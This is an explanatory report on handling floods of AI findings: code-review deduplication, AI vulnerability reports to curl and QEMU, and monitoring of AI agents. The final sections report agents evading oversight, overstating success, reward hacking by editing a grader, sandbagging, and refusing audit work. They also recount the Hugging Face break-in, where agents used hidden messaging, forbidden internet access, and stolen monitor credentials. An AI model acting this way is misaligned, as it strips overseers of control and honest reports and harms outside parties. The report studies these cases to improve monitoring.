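Grouping findings by meaning needs a language model, since reviewers describe the same problem in different words. Paina and colleagues first use a cheap filter that keeps pairs of findings that overlap in location, wording or the code they mention. Gemini 3.5 Flash then judges whether fixing the root cause of one would also resolve the other. In a test with 17,177 pairs, the filter removed 97% of them without losing any of the 67 true matches. The model found 97.6% of the true matches, and 98.8% of the pairs it matched were correct. Merging the ten Luna runs took 180,287 of these judgements and cost $1,007, or less than 4 cents per original finding, which is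 far less than the cost of a person's time.

Asking whether a single fix would resolve two findings also identifies those with a common root cause. In *CIVER*, Song (2026) proposes also making trial repairs to the code, which help find the root cause of several findings and expose false positives.

Companies differ in whether they check findings before or after merging duplicates. Anthropic's reviewer checks each finding against the code's behavior, then removes duplicates. The forum post *Bug bot efficiency* quotes Cursor's description of an early version of Bugbot, which merged similar findings first and then had another model check the merged descriptions. Checking after merging takes less computation because the system checks each problem only once. But if the merged description is wrong, the check may throw out a real bug that one of the original findings described correctly. At Cloudflare,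 a coordinating model merges the reviewers' findings, moves each to the section where it fits best and drops speculative ones, reading the source code when a finding is uncertain.

### From 20 findings to 4

Suppose a developer revises a change that adds refunds to an online shop. The linter and type checker report several problems, and three AI reviewers then return 20 findings. Five of these repeat problems the linter or type checker already reported, despite instructions not to, which leaves 15.

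All three reviewers point out that the code accepts a negative refund, and two notice that it writes card numbers to a log. One finds that clicking the button twice pays the refund twice. Four findings concern refund totals a cent too low, and two concern tax a cent too high. Two reviewers ask for error handling the developer has already declined to add, and one repeats a claim the developer has disproved.

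| Step | Left |
|---|---|
| Findings from the AI reviewers | 20 |
| Drop those that match the linter or type checker | 15 |
| Group findings that describe the same problem | 7 |
| Join the totals and the tax, which use the same faulty rounding function | 6 |
| Leave out the two problems the developer has dismissed | 4 |

The developer sees four flags: the negative refund, the card numbers, the double payment and the rounding function. The rounding flag includes a list of the six places where rounding goes wrong. The five problems that the linter and type checker also found are still in those tools' own reports.

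People recognise most duplicates quickly. If a duplicate took one minute to check and every other finding took ten, the full list would take 56 minutes and the deduplicated list 40. Deduplication would save 160 minutes if each duplicate also took ten minutes. The larger benefit may be that developers keep reading the findings, since repeated alerts were associated with lower acceptance among clinicians in the hospital study.

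### Remembering what the developer decided

A reviewer that starts afresh after each revision will raise dismissed findings again. GitHub warns in its documentation that Copilot may repeat comments that developers have closed or voted down. Cloudflare instead gives its coordinator the text of the previous review and the status of each comment. The system closes a thread if the developer has fixed the problem and otherwise leaves it open. It treats a reply of "won't fix" as resolving the issue, and it leaves a thread that the developer has closed alone unless the problem has become materially worse. If the developer disagrees with a finding, the coordinator reads the argument and either closes the thread or argues back.

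The reason a developer closes a comment should determine whether the same flag can return. In August 2026, GitHub began letting developers mark a closed Copilot comment as "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect" (GitHub, 2026). "Won't fix" should suppress the flag while the code and its purpose stay the same, and "Incorrect" should suppress it until someone changes the relevant code. "Addressed" shouldn't suppress the flag, because the bug may remain or return.

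Developers don't always record their decisions in a form the software recognises. In the forum thread *Bugbot should filter out previously resolved/dismissed issues*, a Cursor representative said that Bugbot checks whether someone has closed or dismissed the flag's thread, so a plain reply calling the flag a false positive might not count. It is more dangerous for the software to treat an open problem as resolved. In *Bugbot appears to resolve prior inline findings after an unrelated commit*, a user reported that a flag disappeared after a change to other parts of the code, although nobody had fixed the problem. In Zheng and colleagues' test, 16% of the errors about a defect's status involved calling an open defect resolved, and 25.1% of all the defects the models missed were open ones they dropped in later rounds.

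Cursor's Bugbot turns votes, replies and human reviewers' comments into rules for reviewing future pull requests, and has produced more than 44,000 such rules. These could stop Bugbot from repeating an unwanted suggestion in every change, but a dismissal that was right for a prototype may be wrong for code that handles payments. A rule based on a dismissal would therefore need a record of that decision and the code it applied to.

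### When merging hides a bug

If a pipeline merges two different bugs into one flag, the developer may fix one and close the flag, leaving the other in place. Failing to merge two duplicates wastes much less time. Suppose, as in the earlier break-even example, that a duplicate wastes one minute and missing a serious bug wastes 120. If q is the probability that two similar findings describe different bugs, both real, then merging is worthwhile only if 120 × q is less than 1 − q, so q has to be below 1/121, or about 0.8%.

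The model that Paina and colleagues used was wrong about 1.2% of the pairs it matched, which is slightly too often by this standard. Most of that risk comes from assuming that the reader never notices the second bug. If the merged flag includes both original descriptions and readers notice the second bug half the time, the limit rises to 1/61, or 1.6%, and the model is accurate enough. The calculation also leaves out the effect of repetition on attention, and including it would strengthen the case for merging.

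*From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes a reviewer called Kleene that shows the developer one comment for each group of duplicates but stores a separate record of each finding, so wrongly merging two different bugs doesn't destroy the evidence of the second.

A chain of matches can also merge separate problems. Suppose one finding is that a discount is applied twice, another is that shipping is missing from the total, and a third covers both problems. A model could reasonably match the third finding with each of the others. If the pipeline joins all connected findings, as Paina and colleagues' method does, all three become one flag, although the discount and the shipping need separate fixes. Splitting the third finding in two before grouping would prevent this, as would requiring every pair in a group to match.

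A single problem that occurs in many places can also produce repetitive flags. Since May 2026, Copilot has grouped similar comments, so it suggests a better variable name once instead of at each occurrence (GitHub, 2026). Anthropic's sample instructions limit minor comments to five and have the reviewer add "plus N similar items" to its summary. A count is enough for spelling mistakes, but if a programmer has copied a faulty permission check into six files, the flag should list all six and stay open until every copy is correct.

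### When the linter doesn't handle it

Telling an AI reviewer to ignore everything the linter covers is simpler than comparing their findings, but it fails when the linter is switched off or its rule doesn't cover the case. For example, a scanner for leaked passwords may recognise standard access key formats but miss a password written as an ordinary word. If the AI reviewer has been told to leave passwords to the scanner, neither will report it.

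In Cloudflare's system, a file can escape both the linter and the AI reviewers. Before the AI reviewers see a change, the system removes files that appear to be machine-generated. One sign it looks for is a marker at the top of the file that turns off ESLint, a popular JavaScript linter. Generated files often contain this marker, but a programmer can also add it to a handwritten file to suppress a warning. Both ESLint and the AI reviewers would then skip that file. Cloudflare makes an exception for database migrations, which change how a database is organised, because tools often mark them as generated even though they need review.

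The pipeline above avoids this by dropping an AI finding only if a deterministic check reported the same problem in the same run. But the AI reviewer will then also raise style issues that the team has deliberately told its linter to ignore. A reasonable compromise is to exclude all formatting findings but require a match before dropping security and correctness findings.

### When agreement is worth something

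Agreement between reviewers is useful evidence if their mistakes are independent. Suppose 100 of 1,000 functions contain a serious bug, and an AI reviewer flags 80 of those and 90 of the 900 sound functions. A flagged function then has a 47% chance of containing a serious bug.

Now add a second reviewer with the same recall and false-alarm rate. If its mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's, both will flag 64 of the faulty functions and 9 of the sound ones. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a bug after taking the flags into account, yields

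P(bug | both flag it) = (0.1 × 0.8²) / (0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.1²) = 0.064 / 0.073 = 88%

When only one of the two reviewers flags a function, the chance of a bug is about 16%. This is lower than the 47% when the other reviewer's result is unknown, because the other reviewer's failure to flag the function is evidence against a bug. It is still above the 12% threshold for checking a flag about a serious bug in the earlier example. Showing only the bugs both reviewers found would discard 32 of the 96 that at least one of them found.

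If both reviewers are the same model and make exactly the same mistakes, the second flags the same 80 faulty functions and 90 sound ones as the first. A function flagged by both then has a 47% chance of containing a bug, the same as with one reviewer.

Most pairs of reviewers fall between independence and full agreement. Let c be the correlation between their flags among functions of the same kind (sound or faulty), where 0 means independence and 1 means full agreement. If each reviewer has a false-alarm rate of f, both flag a share f² + c × f × (1 − f) of the sound functions. Replacing f with the recall gives the share of faulty functions that both flag.

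| Correlation | Chance of a bug when both reviewers flag it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88% |
| 0.2 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 59% |
| 0.77 | 52% |
| 1 | 47% |

The row for 0.77 uses a figure from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3. The models come from three companies, so buying reviewers from different suppliers may not make their mistakes independent. Nobody has shown that the correlation is equally high for code review.

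Research on other tasks also suggests that models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often gave the same answer when both were wrong, and that more accurate models agreed more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. However, the vote included weaker models, which could have pulled its accuracy below the best model's even without shared errors.

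In a bug-finding study by Paina and colleagues, about 7.0% of the findings in a single Luna run matched a bug that maintainers later fixed, compared with 10.5% of the findings that all ten runs reported. This is a modest gain for ten times as much computing, although the measure misses real bugs that maintainers didn't fix. Different models also found many of the same bugs. Another model found a bug 87% of the time when nine out of nine Luna runs had found it, but only 5% of the time when none of the nine had.

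Extra runs can still be worthwhile because they find more bugs. Combining five runs of another model, Muse Spark 1.3, raised its recall from 15.9% to 26.7% of the bugs that maintainers later fixed. A pipeline can combine all five runs and show the reader each bug only once.

The early version of Bugbot read each change eight times, in a different order each time, and discarded any bug reported in only one pass. This vote removes mistakes that depend on chance or on the order of the files. But if every pass uses the same model, and that model is wrong about how a library works, the same false alarm can appear in all eight passes, and the vote won't remove it.

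In *ConceptRM*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) faced a related problem when they trained models to filter out bad review comments. Models that start from the same pretrained weights tend to end up alike, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. To make the models differ, they trained six on different mixtures of accepted and ignored comments. They then used selected combinations of the models' votes to clean the training data for a final filter. They considered it worse to hide a good comment than to show a bad one, so one of the voting rules they tested rejected a comment only if every selected model did.

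A second opinion is more valuable when it uses different evidence. Cloudflare has separate agents try to disprove each finding in its security audits, which at least gives the second agent a different task. A test that makes the program crash is stronger evidence, because the crash doesn't depend on a model's reading of the code. An AI reviewer provides weaker confirmation of a scanner's warning if it has already seen the warning, so a company that wants independent confirmation should have the reviewer read the code first.

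In any of these cases, the reader needs only one flag, with a confidence mark that identifies the sources that agree. "Found by two different models and confirmed by a failing test" is much stronger evidence than "found in eight passes by one model". A company could check a sample of flags with each mark and display the share that were right. That share would account for errors the sources have in common, so no one would need to estimate how correlated they are.

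## When the reports are correct but too many

Higher precision doesn't always relieve the people who check AI output, as open-source software shows. Anyone can read an open-source project's code and report a suspected security flaw to its maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. In 2025, AI tools produced many reports of flaws that didn't exist. A year later, most of the reports some projects received described real problems, but their maintainers were under more pressure than before.

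### From invented reports to real ones

curl is a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has written about its security reports for years. Each report claims to have found a vulnerability, which is a bug that an attacker could exploit. As Stenberg explained in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), the project has a security team of seven experienced maintainers. They quickly dismissed most reports, but an assessment could take anything from hours to several days.

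Some reports were made up. In his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg analysed one in which the supposedly faulty function didn't exist, the crash never happened and the debugging session was invented. curl paid a "bug bounty" for each confirmed vulnerability, which gave people a reason to send such reports in the hope of being paid. On 1 February 2026, the project ended the bounty and left HackerOne, the website that had handled its reports.

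The curl project returned to HackerOne in March, without a bounty. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), published in April, says that invented reports were no longer a problem and that maintainers were confirming 15–16% of reports as vulnerabilities, a rate at least as high as before AI tools became common. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of reports described ordinary bugs, so nearly 60% in total identified a real bug or vulnerability.

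Ending the bounty may have discouraged people who were guessing for money, but the tools also improved. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in one academic benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

The number of reports kept rising:

| Period | Security reports to curl |
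|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3 to 4 a week |
| A week in April 2026 | 7 |
| May 2026 | More than 1 a day |
| A week in late October 2026 | About 10 a day |

The April and October figures come from Stenberg's weekly emails, *Daniel's week* for April 11 and October 24, 2026, and Willison (2026) quotes the May figure. Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that by October, all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI to some extent. The reports were typically accurate but far too long, and many included a working demonstration of the problem.

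In the talk, Stenberg said that better reports take more time to assess. A maintainer can reject a report about a nonexistent function after a quick search. If the function exists and misbehaves, someone has to work out whether an attacker could exploit the bug.

### Forty-five findings from one scan

On 5 November 2026, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. They came from OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic's models scan open-source projects that have signed up. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

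| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

This batch's precision is 91% if any real problem counts as a hit, but 11% if only vulnerabilities count. The completely wrong finding described curl's safe method as a flaw, and the suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

The scanner had rated one finding as medium severity and the other 44 as low. The maintainers lowered the first to low and agreed with four of the rest, so the ratings did not distinguish those four from the other 40. But curl had recently raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability, and might have accepted more of the findings a year earlier.

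Higher precision can add work. Suppose a false report takes one hour to dismiss and a real problem takes six hours to assess and fix. A batch of 45 reports with 5 vulnerabilities and 40 false alarms would take 70 hours. A batch with 5 vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs and 4 false alarms, like curl's, would take 250 hours. Precision rises from 11% to 91% and the work more than triples, but the number of vulnerabilities stays the same. The additional 180 hours produce 36 bug fixes, and maintainers have to decide whether each fix is worth the five extra hours.

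Stenberg has doubts, because AI tools tend to find problems that no user has run into, often by combining options in ways that nobody would in practice. Some findings came with nearly perfect patches, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix. Thirteen days after the email, 11 of the bugs were still unfixed, and nobody had yet analysed another 23 findings that the scanner had classed as ordinary bugs. Stenberg wrote that if the findings stayed this trivial, curl might reconsider taking part.

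### Reports that nobody can judge or fix

QEMU is a program that imitates computer hardware so that one machine can run software meant for another. Bennée (2026), in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, describes a sharp rise in reports to the project from about March 2026. One person filed 120 seemingly valid issues within a few minutes. Bennée counts this as spam, but says bad reports have become harder to recognise. QEMU's developers have had to debate how much time to spend on doubtful reports, since ignoring them could mean missing a real problem.

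One report, on the feature that moves a running virtual machine to another computer, ran to nearly 4,000 words and included a test program. After spending some time on the text, Bennée worked out that tampering with the transferred data could make the receiving program shut itself down. It was still hard to tell whether this mattered, and Bennée expected that an expert on that feature would have to decide. Reading the report takes about 16 minutes at 250 words a minute, but the expert's judgement is scarcer than reading time.

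How serious a bug is depends on facts that aren't in the code. A crash in QEMU may be serious if a cloud company uses the affected part to keep its customers' machines apart, and trivial if hobbyists use it to run their own software on an emulated old computer. The project's rules matter too. QEMU's developers exclude the component that emulates other kinds of processor from their security guarantees, because it wasn't written with security requirements in mind.

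There are also too few people to fix the bugs. Only about two thirds of QEMU's code has maintainers who can review changes and handle bugs, and nearly half of the open confidential issues are in undermaintained code. Developers have already triaged these issues, but Bennée thinks it unlikely that anyone will look at them again. QEMU is experimenting with using language models to send each report to the right developer, but this won't help with code that has no such developer.

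Projects differ in whether assessing reports or fixing vulnerabilities is the bigger bottleneck. Stenberg says in his talk that assessment is the slow part at curl, and that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a problem. By contrast, a maintainer of Netty, a networking library, says that finding vulnerabilities is no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depends on maintainers' limited time. Of the two projects, curl would benefit more from a better severity rating and Netty more from a reliable patch.

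### Filtering before sending

The Netty maintainer took part in a pilot by GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, which tried to supply both judgement and repairs. As Wolf and Cochran (2026) report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, the pilot turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked, private reports for six projects. 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the steps:

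1. Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned each project's code.
2. GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates.
3. Seven Microsoft researchers checked by hand that each problem was real and worked out a fix.
4. The maintainers received the surviving reports privately.

If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than 5% of the findings reached a maintainer. The two totals don't show how many of the findings the filter discarded were duplicates, false alarms, or real bugs that seemed too minor to send.

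The manual checks took about two days per project. For six projects, that is between 12 and 84 person-days, depending on how many of the seven researchers worked at a time. Each report that reached a maintainer therefore took between one and seven hours of expert time. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program in the pilot, said that just reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate, the maintainers would have needed at least 1,000 hours to read 2,000 raw findings.

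By 15 November, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 problems and released 14 of the fixes, which protect users only after they install them. The other 44 problems were still open, even though an expert had confirmed each one and proposed a solution. Filtering therefore shortened the wait for repairs but did not eliminate it.

It would also be hard to check every finding this way. Anthropic says that in six months its models found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software, and that its staff reviewed only about 6,000. At that pace, reviewing the remaining 23,000 would take almost two years, even if the models found nothing new.

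Anthropic's OSS Scanner avoids this bottleneck by sending findings, without waiting for human review, to projects that join, so their own maintainers do the checking. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious vulnerabilities. curl volunteered for it, but a project with fewer experienced people could easily get more findings than it can handle.

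### Is a true report always worth having?

Casey Ellis, who helped build the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, argues that a project should never turn away a real vulnerability. He writes in *Needle problem?* (Ellis, 2026) that a false alarm wastes an hour, while a project that wrongly dismisses a report misses the bug and may lose the researcher's goodwill. The next person to find the flaw may not report it. Stenberg agrees that ignoring real vulnerabilities because AI found them would leave users exposed.

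curl's own records support this. In early October 2026, the project brought a release forward by a few weeks because of one report of a high-severity flaw. It had published only two others of that severity since 2021, according to Stenberg (2026). A policy of ignoring AI-assisted reports would have missed it, since all the recent reports involved AI. A clean scan is no reason to stop looking, either. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, describes six vulnerabilities that the security company AISLE found within days of two other AI tools finding nothing. AISLE sells this kind of scanning, but curl's maintainers had reported the empty results themselves.

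Even a trivial bug can be worth fixing when so many people use the software. Suppose a bug affects one in 50 million of curl's roughly 20 billion installations and wastes one minute each time. It would waste 400 minutes in total, more than the six hours assumed earlier for assessing and fixing it. But a bug that nobody triggers wastes no time, and Stenberg thinks many of the AI findings are of that kind.

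Accepting every true report can also do harm, because trivial reports delay serious ones. If 10 reports arrive each day and a team can assess 5, the backlog after four weeks is 140 reports. If the team reads them in order, a report of a serious flaw that arrives then will wait 28 days. Teams avoid some of this delay by looking for serious claims first, but reporters who exaggerate severity make that harder.

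Handling reports also leaves maintainers less time for rest and other work. curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, and Stenberg describes in *What the bliss taught us* how the maintainers used the time to rest, review proposed features and improve the documentation. No emergency arose and no paying customer complained, but that is only weak evidence that the missing reports didn't matter. Attackers could have used an unreported flaw without anyone noticing, and Stenberg acknowledges that it was too early to tell.

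curl can't simply discard minor vulnerabilities. The public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, CVE, has an appeals process, and if curl refuses to list a real one, another organisation can list it instead. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, therefore plans to be stricter about what counts as a vulnerability in the first place. The bug may still deserve a fix, but without an official advisory, and without prompting companies around the world to respond to it.

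### Who pays when sending is nearly free

In the October talk, Stenberg quoted an example from Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would cost $128,000 in labour before anyone fixed anything. Each finding cost about 9 cents to produce and would cost about $36 to review. Contrast Security sells security tools, so it has a reason to make cheap scans look expensive. But even at three minutes per finding, the review would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

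A company that scans its own code pays both costs, so it has a reason to stop when the findings are no longer worth reviewing. Someone who scans an open-source project pays only the 9 cents and may gain a reputation or a bounty, so they can benefit even when their reports cost the project more than they save.

Large companies face the same imbalance. Ellis cites figures from a talk about Microsoft's queue. Submissions have grown tenfold to about 10,000 a month, while the share with nothing to fix has fallen from a peak of 42% to 24%. That share is still 2,400 reports a month, more than twice the total before the increase. An engineer needs at least an hour to confirm that a reported problem doesn't exist, so these reports alone occupy about 15 people full time.

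Projects are trying to move some of the work back to the sender or spread it more widely. Bennée asks people who find bugs with AI to propose a patch as well, partly because a patch is often easier to understand than the report. Since 26 October, curl has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public so that outsiders can help to judge and fix them. Stenberg doesn't expect this to reduce the work per report, only to share it among more people. Handling reports in public also lets attackers read about minor flaws before users have the fix.

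### Limits on submissions

Leong (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, says in *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* that Apple limited how many reports each researcher could have open at once after AI-written reports of invented or purely theoretical flaws overwhelmed its engineers. The Italian company Bynario then used an OpenAI model to find more than 50 possible vulnerabilities in macOS within three weeks. One could give an attacker full control of a Mac and might have sold for $100,000 to $200,000 on the black market. Apple's system blocked the report of that flaw because Bynario had reached its limit.

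Despite the headline, the cap kept this flaw from reaching Apple's engineers; they didn't overlook it among poor reports. A cap can encourage senders to report their most serious findings first, but it doesn't help if they find the worst flaw after using up their allowance. An exception for serious flaws would have let Bynario's report through, but it would also have given other senders a reason to exaggerate the severity of theirs.

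Ellis accepts limits as a way to buy time but thinks they are the wrong long-term answer, and prefers better tools and education for researchers. GitHub lets projects temporarily limit who can take part, but concedes in *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* that "walls don't build communities".

The effect on newcomers depends on the kind of limit. In October, curl reduced the number of pull requests a contributor can have open at once to two, whether or not they use AI. A newcomer with a single small fix wouldn't be affected. A rule that favours people with an established reputation would shut that newcomer out, yet might not stop an experienced contributor from sending dozens of AI-written changes. However, people can easily evade a per-account cap by opening more accounts.

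Projects need newcomers because some become maintainers. Bennée says that QEMU has long recruited developers from people who came to fix one annoyance and stayed. But newcomers' changes now wait in a more crowded queue. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey in which 234 contributors and maintainers estimated that about a quarter of submitted code changes were low quality or AI-generated. In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third, and burnout was the maintainers' main worry about AI-assisted work. The survey question grouped poor changes with AI-generated ones, so the figures include some good AI-written code. Most maintainers said that AI makes it easier for newcomers to join, but more of them thought new contributors needed extra mentoring than thought they needed less.

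*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites research on 294 projects that accepted one-time contributors' changes at a rate about 18% lower than the researchers would otherwise have expected. Stricter treatment could explain this, but so could weaker submissions. In the paper's own survey of 239 practitioners, reviewers didn't reject AI-written changes outright. They wanted a limited change, evidence of testing and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for the code. They judged newcomers more by how they took part in the review than by the reputation in their profile. This gives an unknown contributor a fair chance, but a maintainer has to start the review to find out whether anyone will answer.

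## Alerts from monitors of AI agents at the laboratories

curl's maintainers can't control how many reports strangers send them. An AI laboratory that monitors its own agents is in a stronger position, because it sets the monitor's threshold, pays the people who check the flags and can switch the agents off. But an agent keeps working while a flag waits for a reader, so even a correct decision may come too late.

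### OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. A language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything an agent saw, every command it ran and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes down as it works). The monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, sorted suspicious conversations by severity and sent the more severe ones to human reviewers within 30 minutes. It read conversations after the fact, so it could not prevent an action.

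The news site SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately provoking misbehaviour. Two OpenAI teams, one for safety and one for security incidents, reviewed these conversations. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as an agent that consistently pursues a hidden plan.

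That is about seven alerts a day. At half an hour each, they would take 23 hours a week to review, a little over half of one person's working time. Most of the systems described so far require more. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, at most one run in 20,000 led to a moderate alert, so the false-alarm rate at that level was no higher than 0.005%.

A monitor can also raise few alerts because it misses many bad runs. OpenAI says its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and found others they had not reported. This is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, and the cases they overlook may also be harder for a monitor to catch. To measure recall on real traffic, someone would have to read a random sample of unflagged runs. If 1 run in 10,000 is bad, a sample would need about 100,000 runs to contain ten bad ones. At half an hour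 per run, reading them would take 25 people a year.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely evaded oversight in about 2% of them and severely overstated their success in about 2%. Some agents added code to a project without permission or falsely claimed that a review agent had approved it. At that rate, 20 million runs would produce about 400,000 severe cases of each kind, compared with OpenAI's 1,000 alerts. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI's monitor missed much, because the agents and their users were different and OpenAI may rate a false claim of success as low severity. It does show how strongly the definition of "moderate" can affect the number of cases that reach a person.

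Severity ratings also depend partly on how the reviewer judges the agent's intent. In one case, an automated process sent an agent hundreds of requests for the time, and the agent began answering with instructions to delete files. OpenAI thought the agent was extremely confused rather than seriously attempting an attack. A reviewer who read the same transcript as an angry attempt to stop the questions might have rated it more severe.

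### AI auditors reading agent logs

Researchers can measure misses more easily on logs that people have already labelled. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash look for misbehaviour that human reviewers had marked in logs from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The misbehaviour included reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a better score, and sandbagging, in which it hides what it can do.

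At a threshold where the auditors flagged 5% of harmless logs, the best of them caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. In one log, OpenAI's o3 model edited the function that graded its work so that every answer would pass, and its chain of thought included an explanation of the change. Every auditor identified this as cheating. The detection rate may be different for real sandbagging, because researchers usually produced the examples by telling a model to sabotage a task and then removing the instruction from its reasoning.

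According to OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking, and the auditors raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. That is a precision of 40%, which many reviewers would find tolerable. With a recall of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, this ratio would arise if about 3.3% of the logs were bad. At other base rates, the same auditor would do much better or worse:

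| Share of logs that are bad | False alarms per 2,000 catches | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 102 | 95% |
| 3.3% | 3,000 | 40% |
| 2% | 5,000 | 29% |
| 0.01% | 1,020,000 | 0.2% |

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate can correct for known error rates, whereas a person who has to find each bad run must still open all the false alarms. The correction is

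share of bad logs = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

If an auditor with a recall of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 5% flags 8% of logs, about 3.2% of all logs contain misbehaviour. This estimate becomes unreliable when misbehaviour is very rare. If 1 log in 10,000 contains misbehaviour, and the false-alarm rate is 5.1% but the researchers believe it is 5%, they would estimate that 0.12% of logs contain misbehaviour, about twelve times the true share.

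Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to audit the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's wording to compare results. A company that uses such a model as a monitor would need to treat a refusal as an error, because software that counted only flags would not distinguish an unaudited log from a clean one.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

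In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in search of answers to the test. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes signs of trouble going back to May:

| Date | Signal | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents were still exchanging messages in June |
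| 27 June | A security tool reported unusual network activity | Responders traced it to the test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A monitoring system raised an alert after agents had overloaded an internal service | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, shut it down and made repairs, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | The security tool reported unusual activity again | OpenAI stopped the test and connected it to the break-in the next day |

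People noticed every one of these signals, so alert fatigue in the narrow sense doesn't explain what happened. In June, the responders read the alert, investigated it and correctly found its cause, but then chose the wrong response. Suspicious network activity may have seemed less alarming during a test of hacking ability, since the agents were supposed to be attacking something.

The responders in July took the problem more seriously, but they treated it mainly as a fault in one service. They repaired the service, and the agents were back on the internet the day after tests resumed. An internal team had seen the message board in May and responders had found it in June, but the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not yet know about it or understand its significance. Giving those groups more time to read alerts would have helped less than making sure their findings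 reached someone who could stop the test.

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced a security incident. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not suspect its agents until after the alert on 19 July, six days after the break-in had ended.

In some cases, the company also received no warning at all. Its chain-of-thought monitors concentrated on internal coding agents and certain large training runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that they did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. The agents were often very explicit in their reasoning, for instance about trying to deceive the programs that graded them. If no monitor reads such reasoning, no flag is raised, so adding reviewers would not fix the problem, though wider monitoring could.

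OpenAI says that its current monitor would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, though it is easier to build a monitor that catches an incident once that incident has been studied. The June alert came two weeks before the break-in and did not prevent it, because nobody stopped the test. An earlier page would help only if people responded to it differently.

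OpenAI adds that the safeguards in its public products, which it had switched off for the test to measure the models' full ability, would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe. But the test asked models to attack software, so the same safeguards would probably also have flagged agents that followed the rules. A useful monitor for such a test has to distinguish an agent that attacks its assigned target from one that attacks something else.

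The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that, inside OpenAI, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. An agent with such credentials might be able to silence the tool, so a laboratory can't safely assume that nothing is wrong when there are no alerts. METR and Redwood Research, which studied the incident independently, found that the agents evaded automated security checks but put less effort into avoiding people.

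### The new monitor

After the break-in, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. Since people could not read so many runs, automated systems narrow them down in stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers before a person responds:

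1. Activation probes, which inspect the model's internal activity.
2. A model-based reviewer.
3. An investigative agent.
4. A further automated investigation.

The probes use little enough computing power to run on every token, or piece of text, that the model produces. The later stages use more but process only what the earlier ones pass on. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors.

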